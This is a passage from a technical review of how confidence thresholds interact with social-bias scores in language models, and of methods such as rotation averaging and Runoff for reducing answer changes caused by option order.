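The audit also compared the BBQ score of answers with confidence above 0.7 to that of answers with confidence below 0.5, and the results differed sharply between models.

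| Model | Categories with a higher bias score among confident answers |
|---|---|
| Clef-flash | 11 of 11 |
| Clef | 9 of 11 |
| Tev1-4B | 8 of 11 |
| Tev1-0.8B | 7 of 11 |
| Laya | 6 of 11 |
| Nimble-9B | 1 of 11 |
| Jev | 0 of 11 |
| Von | 1 of 1 |

Across all models, the bias score was higher among confident answers in 43 of 78 comparisons, just over half. The pattern was clearest for the two Clef models, made by Cloudflare, which had higher scores among confident answers in 20 of 22 comparisons. They also had the largest bias scores in the audit, up to 59.6 for Clef-flash on questions about disability. A confidence filter would tend to keep these models' most stereotyped answers.

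Mozo Quesada and colleagues go further and write that each model's bias lies in its confident answers. But the bias scores of Jev and Nimble-9B were almost always lower among confident answers. These lower scores don't necessarily mean that filtering out unconfident answers would make the two models less biased, because the score depends on how often a model names a person as well as which person it names.

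Suppose a model gives 1,000 confident answers to ambiguous questions, of which 998 are "unknown" and 2 are stereotyped. It also gives 50 unconfident answers, of which 30 are "unknown", 14 are stereotyped and 6 go against the stereotype. The bias score is 16 for the unconfident answers and 0.2 for the confident ones. But among the answers that name someone, 70% of the unconfident ones are stereotyped, compared with 100% of the confident ones.

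This probably explains much of the reversed pattern, assuming the comparison uses the score for ambiguous questions, as the audit's main results do. Jev chose "unknown" on 99.5% of ambiguous questions and Nimble-9B on 92%, compared with 40% for Clef-flash. Most of the confident answers from Jev and Nimble-9B must therefore be "unknown", which pulls their scores towards zero whichever way their other answers lean.

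### Other explanations for the Clef result

Confident and unconfident answers come from different questions. Parrish and colleagues found that the high bias scores on physical appearance in the models they tested came mainly from templates about obesity. If Clef is most confident on templates like these, its confident answers will have a higher bias score because of the questions they come from, not because confidence and bias rise together on any given question.

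Each template produces many similar questions, so comparing confident and unconfident answers within one template would test this. The audit doesn't report that comparison. A developer who filters the answers to these questions by confidence keeps the more stereotyped set either way, but a different mix of questions might not give the same result.

The models also calculate confidence differently. In one of the audit's examples, Laya gave three options probabilities of 0.829, 0.145 and 0.027 and returned a confidence of 0.516, which matches one minus the normalized entropy of those probabilities. The formula that Imperatrice and colleagues give for Jev would turn the same probabilities into 0.74, and models that answer with an option letter would report about 0.83. With a threshold of 0.7, the same answer would count as confident from the other models but not from Laya.

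Differences between rows of the table may therefore partly reflect different formulas. Comparisons within a row are less affected, because a different formula would mostly move the cut-offs. The choice of formula is unlikely to explain why the results go in one direction in every category for Clef-flash and in the opposite direction in every category for Jev.

The audit's question on CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs that differ in the social group they mention, was which sentence was more stereotypical, so picking the stereotyped sentence was the right answer. Clef's average probability of picking it rose from 0.696 to 0.743 among confident answers, and Clef-flash's rose from 0.608 to 0.641. These increases may just mean that confident answers are more accurate, so they may not be further support.

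### Abstention that conceals a lean

Jev chose "unknown" on 99.5% of ambiguous questions, so its overall score could be at most 0.5 out of 100, even if every other answer followed the stereotype. "Unknown" was the correct answer, and software that acts only on the chosen answer would do no harm on those questions. But we can learn almost nothing from the score about which way Jev leans.

One question asked Jev who spoke proper English, a judge or a line cook. Jev gave "can't be determined" a probability of 0.64, the judge 0.36 and the line cook 0.00. The official score counts only the chosen answer, so it treats this as perfect. Mozo Quesada and colleagues also calculated a version of the score that adds up probabilities, and on that version the question contributes 0.36 towards the stereotype.

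Jev's probability-based score was higher than its official score in all eleven categories, by up to 4.7 points. The other typed models had probability-based scores equal to or lower than their official ones, so their bias was already visible in the answers they chose.

Filtering on confidence would hide some of Jev's lean without removing it. By Jev's formula, the confidence on the question about the judge is (3 × 0.64 − 1)/2 = 0.46, so a threshold of 0.5 would discard a correct answer with a visible lean. Among Jev's answers with a confidence of at least 0.7, the probability-based score was still higher than the official one in every category, by an average of 0.8 points, compared with 1.3 for all answers. On physical appearance, these confident answers scored 0.1 officially and 2.7 by probability.

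This lean matters when software uses the probabilities directly, for example to rank people, or when a developer leaves out the "unknown" option. If the other two probabilities kept their ratio, removing "unknown" would raise the judge's probability from 0.36 to about 0.99. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite an independent test of Jev that removed the option from unanswerable questions about stereotypes. Jev then picked stereotyped answers with a confidence of 0.79, which many filters would accept.

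*When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) made a similar comparison using eight short phrases in the style of a child's writing, such as one on learning about volcanoes, that gave no clue to the writer's gender. Clef-flash answered "girl" 85% of the time when the only options were a girl, a boy and a non-binary child, but it always answered that the gender couldn't be told when that was also an option.

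Forced answers can change with the question's wording, though, so they don't simply reveal a fixed preference. Jev's most common forced answer was "non-binary", which it chose 60% of the time when asked to imagine a writer but 33% when asked who had most likely written the phrase. Forced answers can also have low confidence. Only 3 of Clef-flash's 123 "girl" answers had a confidence of at least 0.5. For granite-switch, a typed model from IBM, the same threshold kept 70 "girl" answers and 18 "boy" answers.

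Abstention can also hide knowledge. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) took questions on which models had chosen "unknown" and removed that option. The models then got about 66% right, compared with 50% for guessing.

Chat models raise the same difficulty. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 withheld judgment on essentially all ambiguous questions about race combined with gender, which leaves very few answers to measure bias from. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), models with safety training refused 16.1% of prompts that asked for a decision, but the answers they gave leaned almost entirely towards the stereotype, with a score of 0.980. Like a confidence filter, these refusals remove some answers without removing the lean from the rest.

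An abstention can also reflect a real lack of preference. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, had five recent chat models assess job applications, loan applications and emergency patients. When four applications were identical except for names that signalled race, the models ranked them all equal. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties weren't specific to race.

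The researchers then hid the comparison by giving the applicants different qualifications, and they still found no clear effect of race. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was significant after correction for multiple tests, although a small effect could have gone undetected in the loan and patient rankings. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 positions, at least about as much as any demographic effect. With models like these, a confidence filter may have some order effects to remove but very little bias to concentrate in the answers it keeps.

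### Applying a threshold to stereotyped answers

In the most direct test of a filter, Havinga gave six typed models 570 ambiguous BBQ questions about gender and kept only answers with a confidence of at least 0.5, the example threshold in TypeSafe AI's documentation. With three options, an answer needs a probability of at least two thirds to reach that threshold. The table covers only answers that named a person, which are all wrong on these questions.

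| Model | Answers naming a person | Stereotyped share | Answers kept | Stereotyped share of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| granite-switch | 347 | 76% | 212 | 85% |
| Clef-flash | 190 | 76% | 79 | 85% |
| d1 | 124 | 72% | 30 | 67% |
| Kev | about 74 | 59% | 0 | – |
| pplx | 43 | 81% | 16 | 100% |
| Jev | 0 | – | 0 | – |

The filter raised the share of wrong answers that were stereotyped for granite-switch, Clef-flash and Perplexity's model pplx. For granite-switch, these shares imply that stereotyped answers fell from about 264 to 180 and answers against the stereotype fell from about 83 to 32, so the filter still prevented some harm. For Kev, it removed every wrong answer.

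The results for pplx and d1 are based on few answers. The drop from 72% to 67% for d1 amounts to one or two answers out of 30, so it could easily be chance. Havinga gives no margins of error for the answers that passed the filter.

Option order never changed Clef-flash's answers in the two tests for which Havinga reports the effect of order. On BBQ, the filter discarded 111 of the model's 190 wrong answers, and those that remained were more often stereotyped. If order has no effect on the model's BBQ answers either, none of the discarded answers depended on it.

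The Málaga audit, however, found that swapping the options changed between 3.2% and 7.0% of the same model's answers. Letter labels may explain the difference. The audit gave each option a letter, while Havinga's example requests list the options without letters. On the audit's questions about rich and poor people, exchanging only the letters changed 3.1% of Clef-flash's answers, nearly as many as swapping the options did (3.2%). The studies also ran the model on different software, which could have contributed.

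The filter did much better on another kind of bias. In a separate test, the six models made yes/no decisions about people, such as whether a patient should get priority for a kidney. Five slightly favoured women over men, by 0.05 to 0.10 in log-odds. Changing only the person's gender from man to woman reversed 34 to 110 of 3,150 decisions, depending on the model. Across all the models, both decisions passed the filter in only one of these reversed pairs.

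That result follows almost directly from the size of the shift. With two options, a confidence of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 75%. For the two decisions to differ and both pass the filter, the change of gender would have to move the probability of "yes" from at most 25% to at least 75%, or the reverse, a shift of at least 2.2 in log-odds. A typical shift of 0.1 changes only decisions that were already close, so a filter removes them just as it removes flips.

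Some unequal treatment could remain even then. If the decision about the woman passes the filter and the one about the man doesn't, software approves the woman at once and sends the man's case to a person. Havinga doesn't report how often this happened.

### Wider gaps between groups

A filter can make a model more accurate overall but less accurate on questions about some groups of people. Suppose the stereotyped answer in the illustration above is right for one group and wrong for another, and the model has the same distribution of margins for both. Without a filter, the model is right on 69% of questions about the first group and 31% of questions about the second. With the strictest filter, these figures become 87% and 13%.

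Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, worked out when this happens. Selective classification is the technical name for a confidence filter on a model that sorts items into categories. They give each prediction a margin that is positive when the prediction is right, negative when it is wrong, and further from zero when the model is more confident. The accuracy of the predictions that pass a threshold t is:

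A(t) = P(margin ≥ t) / [P(margin ≥ t) + P(margin ≤ −t)]

For the second group in the example, that is 0.023 / (0.023 + 0.159) = 13%. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a class of symmetric distributions that includes the normal distribution, raising the threshold increases accuracy if accuracy starts at 50% or more and reduces it otherwise.

They then tested filters on five datasets of images or text. In each, a misleading cue helped the model with most items but hurt it with some. Average accuracy rose on all five as the filters became stricter. But on CelebA, where the task was to identify hair colour in photographs and the misleading cue was gender, accuracy fell for the worst-performing group.

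On MultiNLI, where the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, keeping only the most confident half of the predictions raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the second-worst. The gap between the two groups therefore grew from 12 to 20 points. Average accuracy alone would not have shown the worst group's low accuracy or the wider gap.

The gaps shrank when Jones and colleagues trained models to minimize error on whichever group was doing worst. Accuracy was then more similar across groups before any filtering, and stricter filters raised accuracy for the worst group too. This method requires knowing which group each training example belongs to. The models were much older than today's language models, so the sizes of these gaps are a poor guide to the gaps in current models.

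*Who Gets Counted?* (2026) found a related problem when it used language models to infer people's demographic groups from their names and then estimated differences between those groups. The model with the highest accuracy on the names it labelled produced the largest error in an estimated age gap. Leaving out the hard names is harmless only if how hard a name is to label is unrelated to the outcome, and that wasn't true of the names Claude Haiku left out.

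*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested a single threshold chosen to keep the average error rate below 10%. After a moderate change in the mixture of groups, error rates for individual groups exceeded the limit in 47% of simulated trials. Separate thresholds for each group address this, but they reduce the number of questions the system answers and require identifying which group each question concerns.

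Groups can also differ in how many of their cases pass the filter. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) points out that small groups provide less data, which lowers a model's confidence, so a threshold discards their cases most often. The size of the difference also depends on how confidence is calculated. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) had image models distinguish waterbirds from landbirds against backgrounds that could mislead them. When the filters kept 80% of cases, the share kept varied between groups 2.5 to 5.5 times as much with a filter based on the gap between the top two scores as with one based on the top score alone. However, the top-score filter made more errors overall.

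Discarding a low-confidence case may not harm the person concerned, since a human reviewer may decide it more carefully. But if the reviewer is slower or has biases of their own, the people whose cases were discarded are worse off. In hiring, where choosing one applicant means rejecting another, letting a model decline to choose can change who benefits. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found that this option changed how often models selected equally qualified candidates from different demographic groups.

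## Testing stability directly by asking more than once

A confidence filter uses one query to predict whether an answer would survive reordering, rewording or reframing. Software can also test this directly by changing the prompt and asking again. This takes more queries, but it detects actual changes in the answer instead of estimating where they are likely.

For questions with two options, the swap test needs only one extra query. With more options, a second order misses many flips. Khan and Logesh L found that two random orders exposed 77% of Laya's unstable questions with three options, 56% of those with five and 48% of those with twelve. Four orders exposed 92% of the unstable five-option questions and 82% of the twelve-option ones.

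A user can't test every possible wording or frame, but can test a sample of them or avoid choosing between them, for example by stating both the chance of success and the chance of failure. For open models, an activation probe like the one Shaik and colleagues trained can estimate the result of a swap from a single query.

### Averaging over rotations

Software that needs one answer, not just a warning, can combine the answers from several orders. *Rotation averaging* moves the first option to the end of the list again and again, until every option has been in every position once. It then averages the log-probabilities. For K options, where p_s is the probability of an option in rotation s:

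P(option) ∝ exp((1/K) × Σ log p_s(option))

The table shows invented probabilities for three options, X, Y and Z.

| Order | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Y, Z, X | 40% | 55% | 5% |
| Z, X, Y | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Averaged | 60% | 32% | 8% |

Averaging the probabilities gives X, although the model chose Y in two of the three orders. A majority vote would pick Y, and it is the only option when a provider returns no probabilities.

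Three options have six possible orders, and the table covers only three of them. The other three (X, Z, Y; Z, Y, X; and Y, X, Z) are rotations of one another, but not of X, Y, Z. Both groups give the same average if position only adds a fixed bonus, but the averages can differ if an option's score also depends on which option comes before it. Suppose X leads Y by 0.5 in log-odds on content, and Y gains 1.2 whenever it comes directly after X. This happens in two of the three orders in the table, so Y gains 0.8 on average and wins by 0.3. It never happens in the other group, so X wins by 0.5. The averaged answer therefore depends on which group the starting order belongs to.

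The possible orders of K options form (K − 1)! groups of rotations, so four options have six groups and 20 options have about 10¹⁷. On four-option questions, Khan, Logesh and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, compared the average over the four rotations of the original order with the average over the four rotations of the reversed order. The two averages led to different answers on 19% of questions for Qwen3-0.6B and 15% for Qwen3-1.7B. Without averaging, single orders from the two groups led to different answers on 42% and 28% of questions, so averaging removed about half of the disagreement.

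Averaging also raised accuracy, from 49.4% to 54.8% for the smaller model and from 67.4% to 71.2% for the larger one. Most of the gain came from the second order, which added 3.5 and 3.2 points. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) similarly found that about three orders gave most of the available improvement in agreement with human ratings for judges that score answers against a rubric. A few orders are therefore enough to get most of the accuracy gain, but not to find most of the flips.

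### Runoff

Huang and colleagues designed a method called Runoff around their finding that flips mostly involve a few leading options. It has three steps:

1. Ask about each option alone, and turn the odds of "yes" into order-free probabilities.
2. Keep the highest-ranked options until there are at least three and they hold at least 99% of the probability.
3. List these candidates from most to least probable, show the model every rotation of that list, and average the log-probabilities.

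The calculation doesn't use the order in which the user listed the options, so shuffling them can't change the result if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

Huang and colleagues' full method, which rotates the candidates in the third step, had an average accuracy of 69.0%. Accuracy fell to 67.3% when they showed the candidates only once, ranked by probability. They suggest that position bias then always favoured the same candidate. Using the order-free probabilities alone gave 63.3%.

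The computation each method needs can be measured in option slots, where one slot is one option shown once. Rotation averaging needs K lists of K options, or K² slots. Runoff needs K slots for the first step and m² for the third, where m is the number of candidates. With K = 20 and m = 3, that is 20 + 9 = 29 slots instead of 400. The actual speedup is smaller, partly because the model also has to process the question. On bank messages with 20 options, Qwen3-8B took 77 milliseconds per question with Runoff and 308 with rotation averaging. With only three options, Runoff needs more slots than rotation averaging, 12 instead of 9.

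The table gives averages for Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B over five datasets, along with each model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro.

| Method | Flip rate | Accuracy | MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-8B | MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One list | 18.6% | 68.3% | 47.6% | 57.1% |
| Rotation averaging | 9.3% | 70.3% | 53.1% | 60.1% |
| Runoff | 0% | 69.0% | 51.6% | 57.0% |

On MMLU-Pro, Runoff lost some of the accuracy gain from rotation averaging, and for Gemma it lost the entire gain. Huang and colleagues found that the right answer is more often missing from the candidate list on questions that require reasoning.

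Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, found other problems with judging options separately. They had four chat models score each option from 0 to 100. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, whether the answer was right depended on how a tie for the top score was broken for 5% of Claude Haiku 4.5's questions and 21% of Llama-3.1-8B's. Runoff should have fewer ties because it uses yes/no odds, which are much finer than round scores. But an option such as "all of the above" makes little sense alone, and on the 78 questions with such options, separate scoring was 12 to 23 points less accurate than showing the full list. Runoff's first step could drop such an option before the comparison.

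Some flips remain even with Runoff when a closed model gives slightly different probabilities for identical requests. Jev's flip rate fell from 5.3% to 2.2% with rotation averaging and to 0.9% with Runoff. GPT-6 Luna doesn't vary in this way, and its flip rate fell from 13.2% to 6.6% with rotation averaging and to zero with Runoff.

Runoff always uses the same orders, so its flip rate would be zero even if the model were still sensitive to order. Three candidates have two groups of rotations, and Runoff tries only one. Sorting the candidates alphabetically could select the other group and produce a different answer that is just as repeatable. Zhang (2026), in *IJev*, raises this limitation and proposes re-sorting all the options by their averaged probabilities, averaging over the rotations of the new order, and repeating this for 20 rounds. The final answer comes from the average of all the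 rounds.

IJev was between 0 and 1.8 points more accurate than plain rotation averaging, depending on the model, and its confidence was better calibrated on every combination of model and dataset. But with 20 options it needs about 8,000 slots. Qwen3-8B took 12 seconds per bank message with IJev and 0.6 seconds with rotation averaging. Even then, 20 rounds cover at most 20 of the 10¹⁷ groups.

### Voting compared with training

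Combining answers from different option orders can't correct a mistake that the model makes in every order. Khan and Logesh L took a vote among Laya's answers to an average of 4.1 orders per question, weighting each answer by its confidence. Accuracy rose by only 0.6 points, from 69.1% to 69.7%. The version they retrained with shuffled options reached 86.3% with a single query.

Training on the same examples in a fixed order gave 86.6%, so the shuffling didn't cause that gain in accuracy. Shuffling did make the answers more stable, as the lower flip rate showed. The same language model wrote the training examples and the test questions, so part of the 17-point gain may come from learning that model's style.

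Khan and Logesh L also trained a version in which the main part of the network processes each option separately and gives them all the same position. Its flip rate was 0.5%, compared with 7.2% for ordinary training with shuffled options, and its accuracy was almost the same (86.0%). This version needs only one query per question, but using it requires retraining the model.

Hanna and Feng also found that accuracy and stability can change separately. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to reason before answering raised its accuracy on MMLU by 6.5 points, but its flip rate stayed above 50%. When GPT-4.1 mini first answered without seeing the options and then matched its answer to one of them, its flip rate fell from about 20% to 13%, with no significant change in accuracy.

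### What an average conceals

In the three-option example, software that returns only the average reports X at 60%. It would report the same figure for a model that gave X 60% in every order, even though that model's answer never changed. To tell these cases apart, the software has to keep the separate answers as well as the average.

Lower flip rates after averaging can therefore be misleading. When Ok and colleagues combined each order with its reverse, some answers became stable but wrong. In about nine out of ten of these, the model chose the option it had already chosen most often across the separate orders. In these cases, averaging made a frequent mistake consistent and removed the disagreement that might have revealed it.

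Votes can also hide a preference for position. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) had judges compare pairs of responses four times, using two prompts in both orders. Some votes tied two to two because the judge chose the response in the same position all four times. This happened in 909 ties for a Qwen judge, while in only 19 the judge always chose the first response under one prompt and the second under the other. A rule that breaks such ties at random would report a winner even though the judge had shown a preference only for position.

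*What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) instead reports order-sensitive cases separately. In its benchmark, four models each read 200 groups of research papers and propose an experiment for each group. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared 1,200 pairs of proposals in both orders and chose the same winner in 950. In the other 250, the winner changed or at least one verdict was a tie. Wang and colleagues ranked the models using only the 950 stable pairs and reported the other 250 as a separate result, because averaging the two orders "would erase that information".

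The 250 order-sensitive pairs show where the judge had trouble telling the models apart. They include 72 of the 200 comparisons between the top two models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 16 of the 200 between GPT-5.2 and the lowest-ranked model, DeepSeek-V3.2. Leaving out these pairs without reporting them would make close contests look more decisive. GPT-5.2 won 70% of its stable comparisons with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but its score falls to 63% if each order-sensitive pair counts as half a win. The ranking of the four models stayed the same when Wang and colleagues counted all 250 pairs as ties. If the 250 are assigned in the least favourable way, the top two models still beat the bottom two, but the order within the top two and within the bottom two could change.

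Disagreement between orders is less useful as a sign that an answer is wrong. Khan and colleagues tried to separate right answers from wrong ones using the share of four orders that agreed with the averaged answer. This gave an AUROC of 0.70 for the smaller model and 0.80 for the larger, compared with 0.69 and 0.78 for the top probability from a single order. The extra queries helped more when they compressed the smaller model's weights to 4 bits, which made its single-order confidence almost useless (an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.65 for agreement). *On the Relation between Sensitivity and Accuracy in In-context Learning* (2022), which tested older models, reports that withholding the answers most sensitive to prompt changes worked consistently better than withholding those with the lowest probability. Still, when a model's confidence is already informative, the main reason to ask in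 several orders is to find answers that change with the order.

### Re-asking only when confidence is low

A mixed policy asks each question once and tries the other orders only if confidence is below a threshold. Khan and Logesh L's results for the released version of Laya allow a rough estimate of how many queries this would save. They used 3,893 queries to test 951 questions and found 245 whose answers changed. About 171 of those were in the third of questions with the lowest confidence, 50 in the middle third and 24 in the highest. The table assumes that each third needs the same number of extra queries.

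| Questions re-asked | Total queries | Queries saved | Flips found | Flips missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 951 | 2,942 | 0 | 245 |
| Lowest third | 1,932 | 1,961 | 171 | 74 |
| Lowest two thirds | 2,912 | 981 | 221 | 24 |
| All | 3,893 | 0 | 245 | 0 |

Re-asking only the third of questions with the lowest confidence takes half as many queries as re-asking them all, but misses 30% of the flips. Re-asking the lowest two thirds saves a quarter of the queries and misses 10%. Finding one flip takes about 6 extra queries in the lowest third, 20 in the middle third and 41 in the highest. How many questions to re-ask depends on how much harm an undetected flip would do.

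The policy works better on a model with fewer narrow margins. For the retrained version of Laya, only 190 questions fall below the same upper cut-off, and re-asking just those would miss about 5 flips.

These estimates are optimistic because they use confidence averaged over all the orders, whereas a real policy could use only the confidence from the first order. Order-free confidence also takes more than one query, because it needs a yes/no judgment for every option.

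A small random sample of the confident answers can show how many flips the threshold misses. Re-asking 100 of the 634 questions above the lower cut-off should produce about 12 flips, and a much higher number would mean the threshold was too low.

When the first model is cheap enough, the software can skip the first threshold and ask about every pair twice. Li and colleagues did this with Jev before sending uncertain verdicts to GPT-6 Astra. Jev's fee was 0.36% of GPT-6 Astra's, so querying Jev a second time on every pair costs less than sending another 1% of the pairs to GPT-6 Astra.
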